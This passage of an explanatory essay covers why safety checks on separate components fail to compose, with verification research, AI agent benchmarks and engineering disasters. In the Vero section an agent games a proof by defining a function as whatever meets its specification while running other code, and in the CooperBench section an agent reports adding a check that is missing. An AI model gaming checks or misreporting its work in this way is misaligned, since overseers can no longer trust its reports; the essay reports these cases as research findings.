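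Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in 2001 that this standard is too strict for two parties to meet even for a commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing a choice in an envelope, unless they have some help that both trust, such as a shared random string. Commitments that meet weaker definitions exist without such help, but Canetti's theorem does not guarantee that they remain secure as part of a larger system.

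### Capabilities that combine

Suppose one AI agent can read customers' private records but cannot contact anyone outside the company. Another can send emails but has no access to the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can together if the first can pass information to the second.

Spera (2026) gives a short proof for this kind of case in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. He describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for which capabilities combine to provide another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability a system starting with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

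The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. There is one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together provide f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is not.

Spera calls this counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He sees his contribution as applying the idea to AI systems built from separate agents and tools. According to a footnote in the paper, a provisional patent covers his methods, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people that local checks are not enough. However, the proof is short enough for readers to check themselves.

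But Spera goes too far in concluding that validating components individually and then composing them gives no formal guarantee of safety. Backes and colleagues obtained such a guarantee for their flight control system because their contracts described what each computer needed from the others. The local checks in Spera's theorem cover only what a component can do with its own capabilities.

Such checks can fall short because a rule may need several capabilities together. If every rule needed only one, any capability that two agents could reach jointly could already be reached by one of them alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough. Spera looked for rules that need several capabilities in 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of AI tool use, and found them in 42.6% of the tasks. He used an automatic method to label one of the collections, and he does not claim that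 any of these tasks led to harm. Most such rules are presumably harmless. In his example of an AI system that books a trip, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

Spera's method solves the problem by checking the combined set. A program puts all the agents' capabilities together, applies the rules until nothing new appears, and looks for anything forbidden. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k requirements each, this takes time proportional to n + mk, which is fast even for large systems. So his theorem shows only that local checks are insufficient. If the combined set passes, every smaller group of agents passes too, because removing capabilities never makes new ones reachable. But the program can apply only the rules it has, so if nobody has noted that an agent with access to the records can pass them to the agent that sends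 emails, the combined check will also miss the leak.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result for agents that exchange messages. Sender 1 sends the number 1, and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1 and otherwise does nothing. Receiver 2 does the same for a 2. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

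Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that any two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, and so are sender 2 and receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no such list can exist, however much computing power the regulator has.

This rules out a perfect local test, but a cautious one is still possible. Franco and Gershenson define "safe in isolation" as safe when no messages arrive, which is a weak check for an agent meant to receive them. A regulator who sent receiver 1 a few numbers would soon discover the danger and could ban both receivers. The ban would also rule out the harmless pair of sender 1 and receiver 2, much as the small-gain condition rejects some stable loops.

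### Systems with any number of parts

Checking the combined system is harder when nobody knows how many components it will have. A data-sharing protocol, for example, might have to work on any number of computers. If each computer runs a program with finitely many states, a tool can in principle exhaustively check a system of 3 computers, or 300, but it can't check every possible size this way because there are infinitely many.

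Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that whether a concurrent system works for all numbers of components is undecidable. No algorithm can answer this question correctly for every such system, even if all the components run the same finite-state program.

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether some number of connected components can reach a given state, even when each component is small enough to check exhaustively. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Each component represents one cell. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine is currently there and, if so, what state the machine is in, and it exchanges messages with the components to its left and right. If the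 machine accepts its input, it has used only finitely many cells, so a long enough row of components will reach the accepting state. If it never accepts, no row will reach that state. An algorithm that could tell whether some row reaches the accepting state could therefore tell whether any given computation ever accepts, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can do this.

The result still allows proofs that a particular protocol works for every number of computers, and it does not apply to a design with a fixed number of finite-state parts. General methods also exist for some families of systems. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) describes one such family, found by Emerson and Namjoshi, in which identical components in a ring pass around a single token that carries no data. For a broad class of properties, checking that a property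 holds in a few small rings proves that it holds in rings of every size.

Esparza describes another family, in which the components are anonymous and cannot address a particular neighbour. Only the number of components in each state matters, and adding more never prevents an error that a smaller group could reach. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the error, tracking only the smallest groups that could cause it, and this search always ends. If the components communicate by broadcasting, the worst-case time grows faster than a tower of powers 2^2^…^2 with as many 2s as the program has states. If they share a memory that only one can use at a time, the computer memory needed for the search grows only exponentially.

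## What happens when software parts that each passed are combined?

A proof that a protocol works applies to a real system only if the network, disks and operating system behave as the proof assumes. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with published machine-checked proofs.

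The systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. IronFleet and Verdi use established protocols that make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar provides a weaker property called causal consistency, under which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. For example, a user who can read a reply can also read the message it answers.

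In each system, the proofs cover the code that runs the protocol. That code reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of unproved code called the shim layer. The proofs assume that this layer delivers messages and stores data in a certain way, but nobody had proved that it does.

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation, listed assumptions that might be false, and tried to break them. They also wrote a tool that creates the most difficult conditions for a server that the operating system's rules allow, by duplicating and reordering network packets, cutting disk writes short and returning spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

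They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer or the libraries and runtime it depends on, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that check the proofs.

### Assumptions about the network and the disk

Verdi's server was written as if the operating system always delivered a client's whole request at once. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed while interpreting the fragment. The server also used line breaks to separate commands, so a client could insert a second command into a request by including a line break.

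Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. In one test, client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. If the network delivers A's first update again, the server reapplies it and overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C can then see the reply but not the request, which violates causal consistency.

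Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the stated assumptions about communication hold. They were right about the theorem, but it doesn't cover a system where those assumptions fail, just as a proof that a water heater is safe with an accurate sensor doesn't cover a heater fitted with a less accurate one.

Three of the bugs concerned files. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. In another case, a recovering server treated any failure to open the snapshot as proof that no snapshot existed. A temporary problem, such as too many open files, could make it answer clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

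One crash occurred in a function that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. The function builds a list of the entries that a recovering server has missed, and calls itself once for each entry. If the recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The recovering server could then crash each new leader in turn. The function computes the right list, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

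Nine of the eleven bugs in and around the shim layers made servers crash or hang. A crash does not contradict the proofs for Verdi and Chapar, because they cover only safety properties, which a stopped server does not violate. But people copy data to several servers mainly to keep a service running, so these bugs would have defeated the main purpose of using the systems.

Most of these cases are not interaction failures in the strict sense, because nobody had written a specification for the shim layers and checked the code against it. A bug involving a library for the programming language OCaml comes closer. When Chapar tried to send a message that was too long for one packet, the library kept the first part in memory and could attach it to a later message. The receiving server then accepted a well-formed request that no client had sent. The library's manual did not mention this behaviour,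 so even a programmer who read it carefully could have made the mistake.

IronFleet had no bugs of this kind and the fewest unverified components. Its developers had proved, for instance, that every message fits into a packet, the assumption that failed in Chapar.

### Errors in the specifications and the checkers

A network can deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries out both copies might add to a counter twice. IronFleet includes code that discards repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once.

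IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as leaving the application to handle repeated requests. They added a comment to the code saying so. An application programmer who assumed that IronFleet handled repeated requests could still have built on it and got wrong totals, much as Zave's subscriber wrongly expected call blocking to keep a blocked caller out of voice mail.

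The other faulty specification was in an example program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". A second user who sees the post should also see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but it instead checked that the post was not empty, which could never fail because the program had already established that the post said "Uploaded".

The bugs in the verification tools were potentially worse because they could affect any program. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. A separate program read the results to determine whether verification had succeeded, but it stopped after the first message, which reported no errors, and missed the second, which reported the crash. As a result, every program passed, even one that asserted something false. The oversight would have been harmless with a working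 prover, and a program that read both messages would have reported the crash. Because of a third bug, interrupting the verifier produced a message that the files had passed.

These tools were also made of components. The errors arose where one program started another and read its output, not in the parts that do the logical reasoning.

### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is a substantial result. Programmers have struggled for decades with such protocols, which have to cope with servers that crash, fall behind and receive messages in different orders.

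For comparison, they sampled confirmed bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because three of the unverified systems were several times larger than the verified prototypes, and many more people used and tested them.

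The proofs probably helped because an error in a verified component's code can violate a proved property only if the specification or the checker is also wrong in a way that hides that error. A mistake in the shim layer can cause a violation by itself.

The same sample also shows how little of a large system a protocol proof covers. Only 12 of the reported bugs, about 2%, were in the four protocols, while 230 were in the code that stores data on each server and 160 were in management tools.

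On the other hand, testers can use a proof to decide where to look. The bugs occurred in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically amounted to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for just these areas, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They developed the tests from the same bugs, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share in a new system. The study covered only three systems and 16 bugs, so the proportions in each category could differ elsewhere, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed.

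Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which concerned compilers, the programs that translate other programs into instructions a computer can run. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published tests of 11 C compilers using Csmith, which generates random C programs. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved it correct. Fonseca and colleagues report that the tests revealed more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. That is about a third of the average for the 11 compilers, but compilers differ too much in size and features for the ratio to mean much. Both studies concluded that verification reduces bugs but doesn't replace testing, partly because specifications seldom cover a system from end to end. The compiler study found no faults in the verification tools themselves.

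### AI systems that write contracts

People wrote the specifications for all these systems, and several recent experiments test whether AI can write them. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models 300 programs written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program is a chain of two to five functions, in which the output of one function is the input of the next. The researchers removed the functions' contracts but left the code, and the models had to write contracts that would let the verifier accept the whole program.

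Suppose one function returns a number and the next divides by it. The second function's contract must require that the number is not zero, and the first function's contract must guarantee this. If the first contract guarantees only that the number is not negative, the proof fails, even though each function satisfies its own contract. Failures of this kind, in which a contract was slightly too weak, too strong or incomplete, were the most common, at 39.2% of the total.

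Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 13 models, succeeded on 3.67% of the programs at the first attempt and on 7% with eight attempts. With eight attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2% and GPT-4o 0.33%. On two earlier benchmarks of single functions, the verification rates were 58% and 68%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models lack compositional reasoning, but the benchmarks differ in more than the number of functions. They chose functions with many branches, from roughly the most complex 30% of their source. Also, in one of the earlier benchmarks, the models had to supply missing hints inside the functions rather than missing contracts. A better control would remove the contracts from the same functions and test each function alone. If the models failed there too, the low scores would be weak evidence that joining functions caused the difficulty.

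The way the researchers made the benchmark is another reason for doubt. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 Python programs into Dafny in small fragments, running the verifier on each fragment, with up to ten rounds to correct a program. This produced 564 verified programs, and the researchers used 300 of them for the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 later succeeded on 3.33% of the benchmark with eight attempts. The tasks differ, because a model that writes the code can choose a form that is easy to verify, but the model had already produced a verified version of every program in the benchmark when it had a verifier to correct it.

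### AI systems that build verified software

In *Vero* (August 2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues let AI agents use a verifier throughout. These agents are language models that can edit files and run programs. The benchmark consists of 43 projects, each with several modules, which the researchers adapted from real software into Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The projects have 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write all of a project's functions and prove that they meet all its specifications.

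GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its medium setting each completed two. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer test might have narrowed the gap.

The agent succeeded on 87.3% of specifications and completed 27 of 43 projects. An average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. It did far better because its failures were concentrated in a few projects. The difference between the two success rates therefore doesn't measure how often combining parts caused a failure.

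One of these is a piggy bank on a blockchain, a program that accepts money until its owner smashes it. The project has 23 specifications. All four agents proved the same 17 and failed on the same six, both in the main test and when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs. Each of the 17 concerns a single operation, such as the rule that nobody can insert a negative amount or that only the owner can smash the bank. The other six concern every state the program can reach or its whole history. One of them requires the program's recorded balance to equal the money in its account whenever no payments are pending.

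An agent can't prove this by looking at one operation, so it has to find an invariant that no operation can break. The two amounts may differ while a payment is pending, so the specification itself can't be that invariant. A working invariant has to account for pending payments, for instance by adding them to the recorded balance, and none of the agents found one.

In other unfinished projects, groups of specifications also depended on a few missing invariants. The agents that completed a project had usually proved intermediate facts and reused them. In 80 of the 82 complete solutions, at least two specifications shared such a fact, and proofs of intermediate facts made up more than 70% of the proof text in a typical solution.

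Ye and colleagues also found that crossing from one module to another made little difference to how hard a proof was. Within a project, specifications that called the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 percentage points more often than others. This is consistent with the piggy bank example, where the difficulty comes from a long sequence of operations rather than the number of modules.

A missing proof doesn't show that the software is faulty, since the agent may have written correct code and failed to prove it. The benchmark therefore measures how much agents can verify, and provides little evidence of how often their components fail when combined. When an agent completes a project, all the specifications hold at the same time, and no interaction between the modules can violate any of them. The best agent completed 27 projects.

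A solution can meet every specification and still lack something a person wanted, such as efficiency. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. With these replacements they met all 250 specifications, but they had proved only 201 with the original algorithms.

Ye and colleagues found another problem while developing the benchmark. An agent had to write a function that finds the lowest-cost path through a network. It defined the function as whatever cost satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial, and attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead. The algorithm gave the right answer on 20,440 test networks. Both the proof and the running code passed, but the proof was about a different function from the one that ran. The researchers now reject any solution that uses this technique.

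### Agents that add features to the same program

Most AI-written code is tested but not proved correct. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when two agents each add a feature to the same program. In one of its 652 tasks, the first agent must keep an image editable after the user saves it, and the second must make a backup whenever saving would overwrite a file. Both features affect the code that saves images.

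The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the result. The researchers had already written versions that combine the features and pass all the tests, so the features can always be combined, unlike call waiting and call forwarding, whose specifications contradicted each other.

In January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 agents, each writing one feature, succeeded on 28% of the tasks, while a single GPT-5 agent that wrote both features succeeded on 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 47%. The single agent is a useful comparison because it also has to get both features right. Pairs would score lower than agents that wrote only one feature, even if the pairs' work never clashed.

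Weak programming ability could still explain part of the gap, so in the revised paper Khatua and colleagues separately analyze tasks where each agent can implement its own feature. The best models still failed about half of these. They also report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under conditions in which agents solved three. People, at least, can therefore divide the tasks successfully.

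Of these results, the figure of one half is the closest to a rate of interaction failure, but it is probably too high. Each agent was able to write its feature, but the figure doesn't establish that the code it wrote alongside a partner passed its own tests. An agent that was busy exchanging messages, or changed its plan to avoid a conflict, may have produced a feature that was broken before it was combined with the partner's.

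When agents could exchange messages, most models produced fewer merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines, but they did not complete significantly more tasks. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their functions should use, and the program failed even though their code merged smoothly. In another, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate copy and could not see this.

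The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner acted as though that work did not exist. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and unanswered questions or other missing information for 26%.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. If each agent had failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, groups of three would have succeeded about 57% of the time and groups of four about 47%. The steeper fall suggests that extra agents interfere with each other, although 46 tasks from three collections is a small sample.

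Scores had risen by May 2026, when the CooperBench project published results for GPT-5.5. Two agents that could fetch each other's changes from a shared repository passed 51% of the tasks, a single agent passed 56%, and a structured team of two passed 61%. The project scored between 636 and 652 tasks in each setting, and the order stays the same if the unscored tasks count as failures. At this sample size, the gap between 51% and 56% could be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between the two kinds of pair is less likely to be.

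In the structured team, one agent leads, and the two share a task list and a place for notes. When the second agent finishes, the lead merges that agent's code with its own, reruns the tests and submits a single version. In smaller trials of about 50 tasks, teams with the full setup passed 31 of 50, while teams without the shared notes passed 15 of 46. Teams without the rules for how the agents should communicate did no worse than the full setup, passing 35 of 50.

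The May results are not directly comparable with those from January because both the model and the working arrangement had changed. In the shared repository, only 13% of pairs produced different versions that merged cleanly. Another 32% submitted identical code, and when versions conflicted, the test used only the first agent's version. Since 51% of pairs passed, one agent's version must have contained both features in more than a third of all cases. In those cases, the agents had done at least some of the work of combining the features before the merge.

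Most of the remaining failures would have been obvious to anyone who tried to start the joined program. Among the failed pairs that shared a repository, 72% submitted a program on which no tests could run, as did 87% of the failed structured teams. These failures are much less worrying than the case of the blocked caller who reaches voice mail, where everything appears to work. Because most of the failures were so obvious, the pass rates are weak evidence of how often agents produce subtle clashes, which the tests would catch only if one happened to cover them.

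A later arrangement, in CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), avoids merging by having the agents work one after another, each starting from the code that the previous ones have finished. The second agent's task is then much like that of a programmer adding a feature to existing software, but the two agents can no longer work at the same time.

Working in parallel did not save the structured teams any time either. Their median task took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent, even though the single agent ran on busier computers. The second member of a team typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about as long joining the two features and testing the result.

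## How do accidents happen when the components work as specified?

When two coding agents break a program, someone can usually see the failure and try again. The operators of a nuclear plant may have only minutes to act, and may not understand what went wrong until much later. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents.

Perrow started with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed. The reactor overheated, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other instruments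 suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, each failure was trivial and had a backup, and Perrow attributed the accident to the structure of the plant.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect each other in ways that are unfamiliar, unplanned or hidden from the people in charge. An assembly line has mostly linear interactions, because a breakdown at one station stops the next and everybody can see why. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week.

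A 1980 disaster in Louisiana combined complexity with tight coupling. An oil rig drilling in Lake Peigneur broke into a salt mine underneath, and the lake drained into the mine. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Normal Accidents*, reports that the lake was gone in seven hours. The people running the rig and the mine had not understood how their operations could affect each other, and had not communicated adequately.

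Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with four quarters. Some of his examples are:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Mostly complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mining |

Perrow considers accidents inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling (the top right quarter of his chart). He argues that designers cannot foresee every interaction, and that tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work out an unfamiliar one. Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow also doubts that any organisation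 can meet the conflicting needs of such systems. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

Perrow's "system accidents" are not quite the same as interaction failures. He defines them as unanticipated interactions of several failures, so some components do break, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island. They differ from ordinary component failure accidents in that the designers did not anticipate the interaction. This distinction is not entirely firm. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note on aviation, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, which would make a bad interaction another component failure.

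### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pays more attention to accidents in which nothing breaks. One of her examples comes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low setting, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

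Reliable parts were not enough to make that plant safe, and Leveson argues that a system can be safe without them. A railway signal that turns red whenever its power fails may be very unreliable but still safe, because its failures stop trains.

In her account, safety depends on control. A system has constraints it must never violate, for example that a reactor must not produce heat faster than the cooling water can remove it. Controllers, including operators, managers and regulators as well as computers, keep the system within these constraints. Each controller acts on a model of the system's current state. Accidents tend to happen when that model is wrong, or when nobody is responsible for a constraint.

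Perrow argues that the danger comes from the kind of system, and he recommends abandoning some kinds, including nuclear power. Leveson expects each accident to involve a constraint that somebody could have stated and enforced, and she has developed a procedure for finding such constraints in advance. One objection to her account is that an investigator can always name a missing constraint after an accident. Knowing what the engineers could have found out beforehand helps in judging between her and Perrow.

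### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as the craft was about to land. It was supposed to unfold three legs at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, descend on its engines, and shut them off within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground to avoid tipping over. JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives the most likely explanation in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

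A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled contact with the ground. The jolt of the legs snapping into place could set off a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count. At 40 metres, about a minute after the legs unfolded, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. By then the false signal was over, so every sensor passed. The software then acted on the touchdown it had already recorded and shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

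Engineers had tested the legs many times. They had also run the software with one sensor permanently on, and it correctly ignored that sensor and waited for another leg to touch the ground. This gave them some confidence in the software, but they never tested it with a signal that came and went.

The failed assumption was that no touchdown signal would arrive before touchdown. A system requirement was supposed to deal with early signals by forbidding use of the sensor data above a set altitude, but engineers left that sentence out when they copied the requirements into the software specification. The programmers therefore met a faulty specification. The loss also passes the rough test for an interaction failure, because without the jolt from the legs the same software would have landed the craft normally.

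A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had already revealed the false signals when the software team reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review.

A test of the whole spacecraft nearly caught the problem. On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the flight software running. They detected no false signals because an error in a drawing had led someone to wire the sensors incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads by hand to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The flaw was discovered only after the spacecraft was lost, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code to clear the old record fixed the flaw.

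The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's board could not prove that this happened. It considered other causes plausible, such as ground too rough to land on. The evidence for early shutdown is still strong. The board had the next lander's three legs unfolded twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg produced a signal that would have cut the engines.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

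The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit, which measured the rocket's position and movement, was practically the same as Ariane 4's. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one part of the unit's software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

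Ariane 5 gathered horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that its 16-bit variable could hold. The number was part of an alignment calculation that no longer served any purpose, so the error would have been harmless by itself. But the specification required the guidance unit to shut down after any error of this type. The backup and active units ran the same software, so both shut down, the backup first and the active unit a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

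Perrow's suspicion of safeguards fits this case well, because the shutdown rule switched off two healthy units. The engineers had designed the rule for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off a broken unit and use the backup.

The supplier tested the guidance unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on an Ariane 5 flight. But nobody tested it on Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that might overflow and protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They left the one that caused the accident unprotected because they reasoned that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4.

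The board concluded that a simulation of the whole flight control system could have detected the failure. Many such simulations were run, but they used a software model in place of the real guidance unit. The original plan was to include the real unit, but this was dropped in 1992, partly because the unit was supposed to be fully qualified by its own tests.

However, the board found that the supplier could have exposed the error by testing the unit alone, mounted on a turntable and fed simulated accelerations from the Ariane 5 flight path. A proper contract might have exposed it even without a test. The unit's documentation did not mention that its software could handle only limited horizontal speeds. The board thought that stating this limit would have revealed the mismatch, and it wanted such statements to be mandatory for critical equipment.

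The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes this on systems engineering grounds and argues that the real causes lay in how the project drew up requirements for the whole rocket. Both descriptions fit the facts. The unit worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5. Similarly, Zave's call-waiting feature worked properly for voice calls but not on a videophone.

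### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A component was faulty in this case. DW reported that investigators suspected a single malfunctioning sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

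Sensors sometimes fail, and a safe aircraft has to tolerate it. After the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. Boeing had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts of the analysis from the previous 737 without evaluating them sufficiently. MCAS also could not compare sensors and reject a wrong reading, and it had no limit on its authority that matched the hazard.

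Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight tests of the MAX, engineers extended it to low speeds to correct the nose's tendency to pitch up. They considered high speed the critical case and did not update the safety assessment. The review team found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one the regulator certified.

Boeing had analyzed how failures combine across the aircraft, but for the angle sensors it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor gives no reading and the other gives a wrong one. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, and nobody revised the analysis. Boeing therefore missed that MCAS made a milder failure more dangerous. Before MCAS, a wrong reading from one sensor mainly caused false warnings. Afterward, it could also cause MCAS to push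 the nose down, and single-sensor failures are far more common than double ones.

Boeing's other failed assumption was that the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each activation of MCAS, so it reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one. The same faulty sensor could set off several alarms at once, and Boeing had not adequately considered how these might distract the crew from noticing MCAS. Boeing had carried over its assumptions about pilots' responses from earlier aircraft. It had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the officials who assessed training needs were not fully aware of the function.

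Nobody had fully assessed the pilots' workload with a faulty sensor, all its alarms and MCAS acting together. A realistic simulator session with unprepared crews would probably have shown at least that some crews responded more slowly than Boeing assumed, though JATR did not rerun the certification to find out whether a check of the whole system would have caught the problem.

The FAA, as Rushby noted, certifies whole aircraft rather than parts. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX under a rule for modified aircraft that requires a new assessment only of the changed areas and whatever the changes affect, so certifying the whole aircraft did not require analysing all of it again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) judged that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects.

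### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The collapse took less than 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The cause was an uncontrolled rise in voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. Each generator has equipment that disconnects it when the voltage gets high enough to damage it. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further for the rest, and more of them disconnect. The protective equipment completed a feedback loop like the one between the microphone and the loudspeaker.

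A 49-member expert panel investigated the Iberian blackout for the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), and found many interacting causes. These included grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing practices for regulating voltage, and generators that quickly cut their output or disconnected. The blackout had prompted doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

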